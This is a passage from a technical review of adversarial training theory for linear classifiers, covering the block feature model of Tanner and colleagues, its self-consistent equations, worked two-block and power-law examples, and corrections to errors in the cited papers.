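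Taheri and colleagues added a ridge penalty and computed curves for the hinge loss under ℓ∞ attacks. Both errors fell as α grew, and the robust error approached the lowest possible value. They proved that it reaches this value for ℓ2 attacks with budgets up to 1, where μ has length 1. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, especially when data were scarce.

Like Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, Taheri and colleagues found that moderate adversarial training can reduce standard error, and that ℓ∞ adversarial training increases it when the budget or the sample is large. With very few training points, Taheri and colleagues found that the training budget made almost no difference, whereas Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that adversarial training hurt when the data were separable. The ridge penalty may explain the difference, or the samples may have been too small for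 any of the classifiers to be good. Neither group found double descent, which suggests that the peak in regression depends on the squared loss.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi assume that μ is an eigenvector of Σ, which excludes the two-feature example above. Under this assumption, every direction that carries information about the label has the same variance, so a robust feature and a fragile one cannot both contribute. Taheri and colleagues' theorems allow both, but their main numerical examples use equal variances.

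### Two variances and no attacker

Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge(less) Regression under General Source Condition*, studied features with unequal variances, without an attacker. Their "strong and weak features model" is a regression task with a linear teacher, d₁ strong directions with variance ρ₁, and d₂ weak directions with a smaller variance ρ₂. Up to a common scale, φ₁ and φ₂ are the average squared teacher weights in the strong and weak blocks. Each direction contributes its variance times its squared teacher weight to the target's variance, so the average contribution is proportional to ρ₁φ₁ for a strong direction and ρ₂φ₂ for a weak one.

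Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₂². With ample data, it multiplies the teacher's weight in a direction of variance ρ by ρ/(ρ + λ). At λ = 0.1, it keeps 91% of the weight where the variance is 1, but only 50% where it is 0.1. The penalty therefore suits tasks whose signal lies mostly in the strong directions. Richards and colleagues call a task easy if φ₁ is at least φ₂ and hard otherwise.

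In an easy task, the best penalty can be zero even if the targets are noisy and the model fits its training data exactly. For two blocks of equal size and d = 2n, Richards and colleagues derive a condition under which adding a small penalty raises the error. If the variances are 9 and 1 and all the signal is in the strong block, the condition holds when the squared length of the teacher is at least 3.6 times the noise variance. If φ₁ = φ₂, the condition never holds, and some positive penalty is always better than none.

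The weak features can take the place of the penalty. Suppose they are pure noise, with φ₂ = 0, and far outnumber the training points. Write X₁ and X₂ for the strong and weak parts of the training data, with one row per point. The shortest weight vector that fits the targets exactly depends on the matrix

X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of X₂X₂ᵀ is a sum of d₂ squares and is close to d₂ρ₂. The other entries are sums of products that mostly cancel. This second term is therefore approximately d₂ρ₂ times the identity matrix, which is what a ridge penalty of λ = d₂ρ₂/n would add. Richards and colleagues found that, with a suitably chosen variance for the noise features, the error approaches that of the best ridge regression on the strong features alone as the number of noise features grows.

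This conclusion changes under adversarial attack. The noise features vary so little that they hardly affect ordinary predictions, but the model still gives them weights. If d₂ρ₂ stays fixed as more of them are added, the squared length of these weights does not vanish. An ℓ2 attack does damage in proportion to the length of the whole weight vector, so the noise features leave the model more exposed than an explicit penalty would.

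Unequal variances also change the shape of the learning curve. Richards and colleagues found an error peak, in addition to the usual one, where the number of training points equals the number of strong features.

### Two blocks in classification

d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, used the same blocks for classification. A linear teacher supplies the labels, some of which are flipped at random. The learner is a random feature model, a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random initial values while training adjusts only the second. This separates the number of trained weights from the dimension of the data, which a linear classifier cannot do.

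They calculated the errors with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the results matched their simulations with 100 input features. Without label noise, the test error is the angle between the teacher and the student's effective weight vector, divided by π. Their formulas allow any number of blocks and any convex loss.

In the main comparison, a tenth of the directions formed a strong block, with ten times the variance of the rest. In the aligned case, the teacher's squared weights were on average 100 times as large in the strong block as in the other directions, so that block supplied about 99% of the variance of the teacher's score. In the misaligned case, the weight ratio was reversed and the strong block supplied about 1%.

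Alignment made the error fall sooner as the network grew and level off at a lower value, as if the data had little more than a tenth of their actual dimensions. Misalignment usually raised the error. But with the squared loss and noisy labels, a large enough network did better on misaligned data than on data with equal variances. D'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of irrelevant features that Richards and colleagues described.

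The logistic loss had a larger advantage over the squared loss on easier tasks, and experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. d'Ascoli and colleagues consider the aligned case more typical of real tasks, because the most prominent features of an image are often the most relevant to recognising it.

### Two meanings of "strong"

A strong feature in these block models has large variance, whereas a strong feature in the 2018 model correlates well with the label, regardless of its variance. The strong feature in the 2018 model has variance 1, and each weak feature in the running example has variance 1.0016, including the contribution from the difference between the class means.

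When a linear teacher sets the labels, the two meanings are related, because a feature's correlation with the label is proportional to √ρ·|θ|, where ρ is its variance and θ is its teacher weight. The large-variance features are therefore also better correlated with the label, on average, if ρ₁φ₁ exceeds ρ₂φ₂. This condition holds for every easy task with unequal variances and for some hard ones. If the variances differ by a factor of ten, the meanings agree when φ₁ is more than a tenth of φ₂. They disagree in the misaligned case of d'Ascoli and colleagues, where φ₁ is a hundredth of φ₂.

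Neither high correlation with the label nor large variance is the same as robustness. In the two-feature example, the fragile feature has the higher correlation with the label, 0.95 compared with 0.89, but the smaller variance. A feature with large variance may also be useless because it is unrelated to the label. The block feature model therefore sets each block's variance, relevance to the label and exposure to attack separately.

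## The block feature model of 2024 and its exact solution

Tanner and colleagues introduced the block feature model in 2024 and presented it at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They derived a small set of equations that gives the standard and robust errors of an adversarially trained linear classifier in the proportional limit.

### The model

An input x has d features, which are independent and normal with mean zero. The features come in blocks, and all features in a block have the same variance. A linear teacher with weights θ assigns each input the score

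z = θ·x/√d,

and the label y is the sign of z plus normal noise with standard deviation τ (the probit model of label noise). The entries of θ do not grow with d, and dividing by √d keeps the score from growing either. The learner, or student, sees n labelled points, fits its own weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x/√d.

At test time the attacker can add any perturbation δ that satisfies

δᵀΣ_v⁻¹δ ≤ ε²,

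where Σ_v is the attack matrix. The allowed perturbations fill an ellipsoid, which is longer in some directions than in others. Adversarial training uses a second ellipsoid, with its own budget ε_t and a defence matrix Σ_δ, so the defender can prepare for a different attack from the one that comes.

In the block feature model all these matrices are diagonal and constant within each block. Five numbers describe block ℓ:

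| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ_ℓ | Share of the d features that belong to the block |
| ψ_ℓ | Variance of each feature |
| t_ℓ | Teacher strength, the average squared teacher weight |
| Δ_ℓ | Level of defence, the block's entry in the defence matrix |
| Υ_ℓ | Exposure to attack, the block's entry in the attack matrix |

An attacker who spends the whole budget on block ℓ can add a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√Υ_ℓ. (One sentence in the paper swaps the meanings of Δ and Υ. The table follows the formal definition, on which the formulas rest.)

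Tanner and colleagues call the two-block case the strong weak feature model, the name Richards and colleagues had used for their regression task. At the other extreme, each feature can be its own block, with variances that fall off as a power law, as they do in natural images.

The example below has two blocks of equal size and no label noise. Features in block 1 have variance 4 and teacher strength ¼, and features in block 2 have variance 1 and teacher strength 1. The attack treats all directions alike (Υ = 1 in both blocks), with ε = 0.3.

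### Usefulness and robustness of a block

The teacher's score is a sum of contributions from the blocks. The contribution z_ℓ of block ℓ is normal with variance

ρ_ℓ = φ_ℓψ_ℓt_ℓ,

and the whole score has variance ρ, the sum of the ρ_ℓ. The usefulness of a block is the average of y z_ℓ. To calculate it, let s be the teacher's score plus the label noise, so that y is the sign of s. The variance of s is ρ + τ², and its average absolute value is √(2/π)·√(ρ + τ²). For a given s, block ℓ contributes sρ_ℓ/(ρ + τ²) on average. Hence

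usefulness of block ℓ = √(2/π)·ρ_ℓ/√(ρ + τ²).

Robustness is the same average after the worst attack on the block's contribution. By the rule for worst-case margins, the attacker can lower y z_ℓ by ε√(φ_ℓΥ_ℓt_ℓ), so

robustness of block ℓ = usefulness of block ℓ − ε√(φ_ℓΥ_ℓt_ℓ).

In the example, each block contributes a variance of ½ to the teacher's score, since ½·4·¼ and ½·1·1 both equal ½. Both blocks therefore have a usefulness of about 0.40. The attack removes 0.3·√(1/8), or about 0.11, from block 1 and 0.3·√(1/2), or about 0.21, from block 2, leaving them with a robustness of about 0.29 and 0.19, respectively.

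Block 2's features vary less, so the teacher needs larger weights to get the same contribution from them, and this makes the block easier to attack. When two blocks are equally useful and equally exposed, the budget at which robustness reaches zero is proportional to the features' standard deviation. It is 1.13 for block 1 and 0.56 for block 2. At budgets between these values, block 1 is a robust feature and block 2 is a useful, non-robust one in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

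The blocks' usefulness values add up to the usefulness of the teacher's whole score, which is 0.80, but their robustness values do not add up in the same way. The whole score has a robustness of 0.56, while the two blocks' values sum to 0.48. The sum is lower because each block's value assumes that the attacker uses the full budget on that block, and an attacker who faces both has to divide it.

Usefulness also depends on the scale of the teacher. Doubling θ and τ doubles every usefulness without changing a single label, so the numbers are comparable only between blocks of the same task. What limits accuracy is usefulness relative to √ρ. Tanner and colleagues show that no student's standard error can be below

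(1/π)·arccos(√(π/(2ρ))·U),

where U is the usefulness of the whole score. Without label noise this bound is zero. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the values in several of their experiments, it is 1.6%.

### How the model differs from the 2018 task

Tanner and colleagues built on the distinction between useful and robust features from the 2018 and 2019 work, but their model does not generalise the 2018 task.

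| | 2018 model | Block feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust part | One feature, however large d is | A block whose size grows with d |
| Labels | The label comes first and shifts the features' means | The input comes first and a teacher labels it |
| Attack | ℓ∞: every feature can move by ε | Ellipsoidal: the features share one budget |
| Training data | The whole distribution | n points, with n/d fixed |
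| Classifiers | Any classifier (Theorem 2.1) or a linear SVM (Theorem 2.2) | Linear classifiers with a ridge penalty |

No feature in a block is strong in the 2018 sense. With d = 10,000, a typical feature in either block of the example has a correlation of about 0.008 with the label, compared with 0.04 for the weak features and 0.9 for the strong feature in the 2018 example. A block is useful only because it pools thousands of such features. A student that copies the teacher's weights on one block and ignores the other has 75% accuracy with either block.

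In the block feature model, a single strong feature would lose its influence on the score as d grows, because its share of the features tends to zero. It would keep that influence only if its teacher weight grew like √d, which the theory's assumptions exclude.

The attacks in the two models are similar, although they are measured in different norms. In the 2018 example, η is 4/√d, and the attack that reverses the weak features moves each of them by 8/√d. The Euclidean length of this perturbation is (8/√d)·√d = 8 for every d. An attack of order 1/√d per feature is therefore also an ℓ2 attack of constant length, like the attacks in the block feature model.

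For the classifier that averages the weak features, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks coincide. Its weights are all equal, so the worst ℓ2 perturbation of length 8 moves every feature by 8/√d. If the weights are normally distributed with equal variance, as a student's weights roughly are within a block, the ℓ∞ attack has about 80% of the effect of the ℓ2 attack of the same length.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks differ in their effect on the strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 8/√d hardly changes it. An ℓ2 attacker can apply a perturbation of length 8 entirely to this feature, and anything above 1 is enough to reverse its sign. The robust accuracy of the classifier that uses only the strong feature would then fall from 95% to zero. The 2018 trade-off therefore depends on limiting the change to each feature separately. An ellipsoidal attack can reproduce this limit if the strong feature's exposure Υ is less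 than 1/64.

The two models also respond differently to weak attacks because they produce labels differently. In the 2018 example, the pooled weak feature lies about four standard deviations from the boundary, so attacks well below η have almost no effect. In the block feature model, the teacher's score is normal with mean zero and many points lie close to the boundary, so even a perfect student's robust error initially rises in proportion to ε. In the example, it is already 18.7% at ε = 0.3.

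### From four averages to the errors

Theorem 3.1 of Tanner and colleagues gives the errors of the student that minimises

the sum over training points of max g(y w·(x + δ)/√d), plus (λ/2)‖w‖₂²,

where g is a convex loss that never increases with the margin, and the maximum is over the training ellipsoid. The first step is to replace the inner maximum with its closed form, so that each term becomes

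g(y w·x/√d − ε_t√P), with P = wᵀΣ_δw/d.

As in the earlier Gaussian analyses, the student's errors depend on only a few averages over its weights. Writing Σ_x for the covariance matrix of the inputs, they are:

- m = θᵀΣ_xw/d, the covariance of the teacher's and the student's scores
- q = wᵀΣ_xw/d, the variance of the student's score
- P = wᵀΣ_δw/d, the squared effect of a training attack with budget 1
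- A = wᵀΣ_vw/d, the squared effect of a test attack with budget 1

Physicists call such quantities order parameters. In the limit, each takes the same value for almost every training set.

On a new input, the student's score and the teacher's noisy score s are jointly normal with mean zero. Their correlation is

r = m/√((ρ + τ²)q).

Two such variables have opposite signs with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, which gives

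standard error = arccos(r)/π.

For the boundary error, divide the student's score by its standard deviation √q and call the result ν. The attack can move ν by εκ, where κ = √(A/q). A point adds to the boundary error if ν has the correct sign and a size below εκ. The teacher's label is +1 with probability Φ(rν/√(1 − r²)) given ν, and the two labels are symmetric, so

boundary error = 2∫ Φ(rν/√(1 − r²)) h(ν) dν, from ν = 0 to εκ,

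where h is the standard normal density. The robust error is the sum of the two. All that matters about a student is therefore its agreement with the teacher, r, and its exposure, κ.

These formulas hold for any fixed student, however it was found. The table applies them to four students in the example. Each has the teacher's weights, but in some the weights on one block are reduced or removed.

| Student | r | κ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
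|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | 1 | 0.79 | 0% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Block 2 weights reduced by a quarter | 0.99 | 0.72 | 4.5% | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| Block 1 only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| Block 2 only | 0.71 | 1.00 | 25.0% | 13.2% | 38.2% |

The last two students have the same standard error because the blocks are equally useful, but the one that relies on the less robust block has twice the boundary error. The second student's robust error is very close to the lowest that any linear classifier can have at this budget. So a trade-off exists here even with perfect knowledge of the task, although the gain in robust accuracy is small compared with the loss of standard accuracy.

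A higher r lowers the standard error and raises the boundary error, and Tanner and colleagues trace the trade-off to this. But for a fixed κ, a higher r always lowers the sum of the two, which is the robust error. Some standard errors become boundary errors, which leaves the robust error unchanged, and others become correct even under attack, which lowers it. A student gains robustness by turning away from the teacher only if this lowers κ, as it does for the second student in the table.

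### The self-consistent equations

Computing the four averages from their definitions would require training the student first. Theorem 3.1 replaces the training problem, which has d unknowns, with eight equations in eight unknowns. The unknowns are m, q, P, a further quantity V, and a partner for each, written m̂, q̂, P̂ and V̂.

The first group of equations describes the effect of a training point on the student. Let ω be the student's score for a training point when that point is left out of the training set. Since the point is then new to the student, ω is normal with variance q. Putting the point back moves the score to the value x that minimises

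(x − ω)²/(2V) + g(yx − ε_t√P).

The loss pulls the score towards a larger margin, and the first term resists. V measures how easily a single point can move its own score. Let f = (x − ω)/V be the strength of the pull. Then

- m̂ = α E[Σ_y Z′ f]
- q̂ = α E[Σ_y Z f²]
- V̂ = −α E[Σ_y Z ∂f/∂ω]
- P̂ = α (ε_t/√P) E[Σ_y Z y f]

The expectation is over ω, and each sum runs over the two labels. Z = Φ(yu/√(ρ + τ² − m²/q)), with u = mω/q, is the probability of label y given ω, and Z′ is its derivative with respect to u. This group depends on the loss, the label noise, the sample complexity α and the training budget. The block variances enter it only through ρ.

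The second group describes the weights that result. In the limit, the student's weight on feature j of block ℓ behaves like

wⱼ = (m̂ψ_ℓθⱼ + √(q̂ψ_ℓ)·noise)/D_ℓ, with D_ℓ = λ + V̂ψ_ℓ + P̂Δ_ℓ,

where the noise is standard normal. So m̂ is the strength of the signal from the teacher, and q̂ is the strength of the noise from the finite sample. The denominator shrinks the weights in three ways. The ridge penalty λ treats all features alike, V̂ψ_ℓ acts more strongly on features of large variance, and P̂Δ_ℓ acts more strongly on defended blocks. Adversarial training thus acts partly like a ridge penalty whose strength the defence matrix sets block by block.

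Inserting these weights into the definitions of the averages gives sums over the blocks:

- m = Σ φ_ℓ m̂ψ_ℓ²t_ℓ/D_ℓ
- q = Σ φ_ℓ (m̂²ψ_ℓ³t_ℓ + q̂ψ_ℓ²)/D_ℓ²
- V = Σ φ_ℓψ_ℓ/D_ℓ
- P = Σ φ_ℓΔ_ℓ (m̂²ψ_ℓ²t_ℓ + q̂ψ_ℓ)/D_ℓ²

A has the same formula as P, with Υ_ℓ in place of Δ_ℓ. It is calculated last because the student is trained without the test attack. The second group depends on the blocks and the ridge penalty, but not directly on the loss or the number of training points.

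To solve the equations, a computer starts from a guess for m, q, V and P, calculates their four partners from the first group, inserts these into the second group to get new values, and repeats until the values stop changing. Each round needs only one-dimensional integrals and a sum over blocks, so its running time does not depend on d.

In the December 2024 version, the theorem wrongly gives P̂ a minus sign, which would make the attack reduce the shrinkage, and the formulas for P and A have the wrong powers of the variance. The appendix has the correct sign and powers. As a check, P must equal q whenever the defence matrix equals the covariance matrix, and the formulas above satisfy this.

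The factor in P̂ also varies between papers. Tanner and colleagues give ε_t/(2√P), while *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) gives 2ε/√P in a closely related theorem. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂², differentiating the training loss gives ε_t/√P.

### A case to solve by hand

For the logistic loss the equations require a computer, but the loss g(t) = −t makes them simple. Every training point then pulls with the same strength, so f = y. The first group reduces to

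m̂ = α√(2/π)/√(ρ + τ²), q̂ = α, V̂ = 0, P̂ = αε_t/√P.

Without adversarial training, P̂ is zero, and the student is the averaging classifier, whose weights are proportional to the sum of yx over the training points.

In the example with α = 2 and λ = 1, m̂ is about 1.60 and q̂ is 2. The second group then gives m = 3.99, q = 38.6 and A = 11.4. The correlation r is 0.64, which corresponds to a standard error of 27.8%. With κ = 0.54 and a test budget of 0.3, the boundary error is 6.8%.

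We now add adversarial training with ε_t = 0.3 and a defence that favours block 2, with Δ = (½, 3/2). Only P and P̂ remain unknown. Starting from P̂ = 0, the formula for P gives 7.96, and the formula for P̂ then gives 0.213. Repeating these two steps gives P̂ = 0.252, 0.259 and then 0.260, where it settles. The denominators are 1.13 for block 1 and 1.39 for block 2, so the defence reduces the weights on block 2 by 19% relative to those on block 1.

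The standard error rises to 28.6% and the boundary error falls to 6.6%, so the robust error increases slightly, from 34.6% to 35.2%. The averaging classifier weights each feature by its variance, and even before the defence it gives block 2 only a quarter of the teacher's relative weight. Defending block 2 moves the student further from the best linear classifier, which gives the block about three quarters of the teacher's relative weight.

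If the defence were uniform, both denominators would be equal, and adversarial training would shorten the weight vector without changing any prediction. This happens only with the linear loss, for which V̂ is zero. With the logistic loss, V̂ is positive, and the two blocks respond differently even to a uniform defence.

### Why the equations hold

Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attack's effect, ε_t√P, depends on all the weights at once. Tanner and colleagues treat P as a separate variable and add the constraint dP = wᵀΣ_δw, with P̂ as its multiplier. When P and P̂ are fixed, the attack only shifts every margin by a constant, and the constraint only adds a quadratic penalty on the weights. The problem then becomes ordinary training with a modified loss and penalty, for which Loureiro and colleagues proved equations in 2022. The two remaining equations make P and P̂ consistent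 with the solution.

The proof connects all eight equations to the trained student using an algorithm called generalised approximate message passing. The algorithm alternates between estimating the score of each training point from the current weights and estimating each weight from the current scores. A simple version would go wrong because each weight estimate influences the scores, which are then treated as new evidence about that same weight. The algorithm removes this feedback by subtracting a correction called the Onsager term.

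After the correction, the errors in the estimates behave like fresh normal noise at every step if the data matrix is very large and has independent normal entries. The algorithm's performance then depends only on the size of the signal and of the noise. A short recursion called state evolution, which Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013, tracks both from one step to the next. In the adversarial version, each step also updates P and P̂. When the weights stop changing, they minimise the training loss, and the recursion has reached a fixed point. The conditions for that fixed point are the self-consistent equations.

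The paper only sketches the argument that the algorithm's final weights solve the training problem, but two other derivations lead to equations of the same form. Tanner and colleagues give one in an appendix, using the replica method. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* gives the other, using Gordon's min-max theorem, which also underlies the earlier results of Javanmard, Taheri and their colleagues. That paper also establishes that the solution is unique.

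The 2026 paper allows ridge penalties that weight directions differently. For features of equal variance, it also covers ℓp attacks with p above 1, including ℓ∞, and other penalties such as the ℓ1 norm. The budget of an ℓ∞ attack must shrink like 1/√d, as in the 2018 model, for the attack to have a finite effect in the limit.

Tanner and colleagues extend their equations to a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, in which the attacker takes one gradient step of fixed length instead of finding the worst perturbation. In a linear model, this lowers every margin by ε_t wᵀΣ_δw/(√d‖w‖₂). The formula includes ‖w‖₂, which becomes an additional order parameter. When the defence matrix Σ_δ is the identity, the single step is the worst perturbation, so the two methods coincide.

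### Simulations and assumptions

Theorem 3.1 describes a limit, so Tanner and colleagues compared it with training in 1,000 dimensions. For each of a range of sample complexities, they minimised the adversarial logistic loss on simulated data and averaged the errors over 20 runs. The test budget was 0.2, the label noise 0.05 and the ridge penalty 0.001.

Four of the tasks had a single block with high or low usefulness and robustness. For example, a block with variance 0.5 and teacher strength 2 has a usefulness of 0.80 and a robustness of 0.51. A block with variance 2 and teacher strength 0.5 has the same usefulness but a robustness of 0.66. Another set of simulations used two blocks, with variances in the ratio 25 to 1, and three defences. The measured errors agreed well with the predicted curves in both sets. This supports the equations and shows that 1,000 features are enough for the limit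 to be a good approximation, but the data came from the model itself.

The theorem assumes that the attack and defence matrices are positive definite, so every direction is at least slightly exposed, and that they do not depend on the particular teacher vector. It therefore covers an attacker who knows which block matters more to the teacher, but not one who aims the ellipsoid at the teacher's exact direction.

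The formulas also use only the diagonal entries of the attack and defence matrices, measured along the principal directions of the data. The 2026 paper explicitly requires the defence matrix to have the same principal directions as the covariance matrix. All the matrices in the block feature model are diagonal, so they meet this condition.

The most restrictive assumption is that the inputs are Gaussian. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, cite work on Gaussian universality, which has found that simple Gaussian models often predict errors on more complex data surprisingly well, because a score summed over many features can be nearly normal even when the features are not. But that work mostly concerns training without an attacker, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether the same holds for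 adversarial training.

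## What the block feature model shows about training and defence

In the block feature model, a student's errors depend only on its agreement with the teacher (r) and its exposure to attack (κ). Adversarial training can therefore help only by changing r or κ. Tanner and colleagues used this to work out when adversarial training helps and which features it should defend.

### Why standard and boundary error pull apart

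As the previous section explained, closer alignment with the teacher lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio et al.) states this relation the wrong way round. The boundary error rises because a better-aligned student correctly classifies more of the points whose score is within εκ standard deviations of zero, but still gets all of them wrong under attack. These points make up a share 2Φ(εκ) − 1 of all inputs, whatever the value of r.

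A higher r only means that the student classifies more of these points correctly before the attack. With κ = 0.79 and ε = 0.3, for example, 18.7% of points are within reach. A guessing student (r = 0) gets half of them right and has a boundary error of 9.4%, while a student with r = 1 gets all of them right and has a boundary error of 18.7%.

The robust error counts every point within reach, and beyond that only the points that the student gets wrong:

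robust error = share within reach + share wrong and out of reach.

Closer alignment with the teacher reduces the second share and leaves the first unchanged. Only a lower κ reduces the first.

### One block: adversarial training stops mattering

In a model with a single block, adversarial training changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant times 1/α once α is large enough (Tanner and colleagues, Proposition 4.1). The effect of the training budget ε_t therefore vanishes as the amount of data grows.

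With only one block, the exposure κ is the same for every student. In general, κ² is a weighted average of Υ_ℓ/ψ_ℓ, each block's exposure to attack divided by its variance, and a block's weight is its share of the variance of the student's score. A single block has all the weight, so κ = √(Υ/ψ).

That leaves r. By the weight formula in the previous section, each of the student's weights is a multiple of the teacher's weight plus noise, divided by a denominator D that depends on the block. With one block, all weights have the same denominator, which rescales the score without changing any prediction. Only the ratio of signal to noise matters. The signal m̂ grows in proportion to α and the noise √q̂ in proportion to √α, so the student's direction converges to the teacher's. Inserting the weights into the formulas for m and q gives

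r = √(ρ/(ρ + τ²)) / √(1 + C/α), with C = αq̂/(m̂²ρ).

The loss and the training budget affect r only through C. As α grows, C tends to a constant and its influence on r disappears.

For the classifier that averages yx over the training points, C is about 1.57. With ρ = 1 and label noise τ = 0.05, its standard error is 4.3% at α = 100, 2.0% at α = 1,000 and 1.64% at α = 10,000, and the limit is 1.59%. The gap to the limit shrinks roughly tenfold between α = 1,000 and α = 10,000, consistent with the 1/α rate, but this rate holds only when there are many hundreds of points per dimension. Without label noise, an adversarially trained student approaches its limit more slowly, with a standard error proportional to 1/√α.

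In Tanner and colleagues' simulations with single blocks, adversarial training had less effect as α increased. The limiting standard error depended mainly on the block's usefulness, and the limiting boundary error mainly on its robustness. For example, two equally useful blocks with variances 0.5 and 2 both have a limiting standard error of 1.6% at ε = 0.2, but their limiting boundary errors are 20.7% and 9.7%, respectively. Tanner and colleagues also show that the robust error can tend to zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attack.

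The proposition has two limits that the paper does not mention. The paper states it for every training budget, but with ample data, a budget above the point where the block's robustness reaches zero drives all the weights to zero and leaves no classifier to compare. The proposition also does not cover the setting of Javanmard and colleagues, although the paper says it does. Their data form a single block, but their task is regression, where the length of the weight vector matters as well as its direction, and adversarial training changes the errors even with unlimited data.

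### Two blocks: room for a trade-off

With a second block, κ can change because the student can shift weight between the blocks. The two blocks in the previous section's example are equally useful and have variances 4 and 1. The ratio Υ/ψ is ¼ for block 1 and 1 for block 2, the fragile block.

Suppose the student copies the teacher's weights on block 1 and uses c times the teacher's weights on block 2. Then

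r = (1 + c)/√(2(1 + c²)) and κ = √((¼ + c²)/(1 + c²)).

Both fall as c decreases from 1. At ε = 0.3 the errors are as follows:

| c | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Within reach | Wrong and out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 14.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

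At c = 0.8 the student misclassifies 3.5% of unperturbed points, but nearly all of them lie so close to its boundary that they would fail under attack anyway. They therefore add almost nothing to the robust error, while the lower κ puts 1.2% of all points out of the attacker's reach. At c = 0.5 many of the student's mistakes lie beyond that reach, and they raise the robust error by more than the lower κ reduces it. The robust error is lowest, at 17.4%, when c ≈ 0.74. At that point the student has lost 4.7 points of standard accuracy and gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

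Under a weaker attack, turning the student away from the teacher starts to raise the robust error sooner, because fewer of the student's mistakes are within the attack's reach. At ε = 0.1, reducing c from 1 to 0.8 raises the robust error from 6.3% to 7.2%, and even the best value of c improves on the teacher's weights by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Moving the defence to the fragile block

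Adversarial training can produce such a student. With unlimited data the noise in the weights vanishes, a fixed ridge penalty becomes negligible, and the weight formula gives

c = (1 + sΔ₁/ψ₁)/(1 + sΔ₂/ψ₂), with s = P̂/V̂.

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the levels of defence, and s measures how strongly adversarial training shrinks the weights. Without adversarial training, s is zero and c is 1. In the example with a uniform defence, c falls from 1 towards ¼ as the training budget approaches about 1.26, where all the weights reach zero.

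Proposition 4.2 describes what happens when the defender moves a little protection from one block to the other. It assumes two blocks, unlimited data, a uniform attack, ψ₁ > ψ₂ and Δ₂ψ₁ ≥ Δ₁ψ₂. The last condition is the same as Δ₂/ψ₂ ≥ Δ₁/ψ₁, which means c is at most 1. The student therefore already gives the fragile block no more relative weight than the teacher does.

Moving protection to the fragile block lowers c further. The student turns away from the teacher, so r falls and the standard error rises. Less of its score comes from the exposed block, so κ falls too, and the lower r and κ both reduce the boundary error. Write r′ and κ′ for the rates at which r and κ change as the defence moves. The robust error falls if

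2ε h(εκ) Φ(rεκ/√(1 − r²)) |κ′| > exp(−ε²κ²/(2(1 − r²))) |r′| / (π√(1 − r²)),

where h is the standard normal density. The left side is the rate at which correctly classified points leave the attacker's reach. The right side is the rate at which the student starts to misclassify points that are out of reach. In the example with ε = 0.3, the condition holds until c has fallen to about 0.74.

In the printed proposition, the signs instead move the defence to the robust block, the inequality is reversed, and the factors |κ′| and |r′| are missing. The paper therefore concludes that the condition always holds for small ε. The expansion in the paper's appendix gives the corrected version, in which the condition fails for small ε unless the student is almost perfectly aligned with the teacher. This makes sense because, under a very weak attack, the robust error is nearly the same as the standard error,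 which the shift increases.

The printed version also requires the shift to exceed some threshold. But to first order, every effect is proportional to the size of the shift, so the size cannot determine whether an error rises or falls. The argument instead requires that s does not fall enough to cancel the shift.

### Three defences compared

Tanner and colleagues tested the effect numerically on two blocks with variances 5 and 0.2 and equal teacher strengths. The test attack was uniform with ε = 0.2. They trained students with three defences, (Δ₁, Δ₂) = (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), rescaled so that each had the same total, and compared them at the same training budget. (They describe the two blocks as equally useful, but with these values the fragile block would need 25 times as many features as the other.)

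At large α, defences that protected the fragile block more had higher standard error and lower boundary error, as the corrected proposition predicts. The robust error did not always change in the same direction. Training with a single gradient step instead of the worst perturbation made the differences between defences larger, and protecting the fragile block then gave the lowest robust error at large α.

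All three defences act mainly on the fragile block, even the one meant to protect the robust block. The formula for c depends on Δ_ℓ/ψ_ℓ rather than on Δ_ℓ alone, because the same perturbation matters more to a feature that varies less. This ratio is larger for the fragile block than for the robust block by a factor of 50 under the third defence, 25 under the uniform defence, and still 12.5 under the first, which favours the robust block. Tanner and colleagues explain the success of uniform defence in the same way, saying that it prioritises the fragile features without having to identify them and affects the robust features less because their margins are larger.

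### Power-law variances

In the power-law version of the model, Tanner and colleagues gave feature i a variance proportional to i^(−β), with β = 1.5 in the main comparison. Attack, defence and teacher strength were uniform. With ample data, adversarial training again lowered the boundary error and raised the standard error, and the robust error did not always fall.

Such a spectrum leaves much more room for improvement than the two-block example. With 1,000 features, β = 1.5 and an average variance of 1, the first ten features have 78% of the total variance, and 947 features have below-average variance. Without label noise, a student with exactly the teacher's weights has a robust error of 15.9% at ε = 0.2. A student that keeps these weights on the 100 features with the largest variance and ignores the other 900 has a standard error of 7.4% and a robust error of 10.3%. Ignoring the small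 features reduces robust error because they supply 5% of the variance of the teacher's score but 90% of the squared length of its weight vector, and an ℓ2 attack can shift the score in proportion to the vector's length.

Tanner and colleagues also varied β while holding the usefulness of the whole score fixed. A larger β concentrates the variance in fewer features, which increases the share of fragile ones. When β = 0, all variances are equal and Proposition 4.1 applies, so adversarial training has no effect in the limit of ample data.

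### Two checks on images

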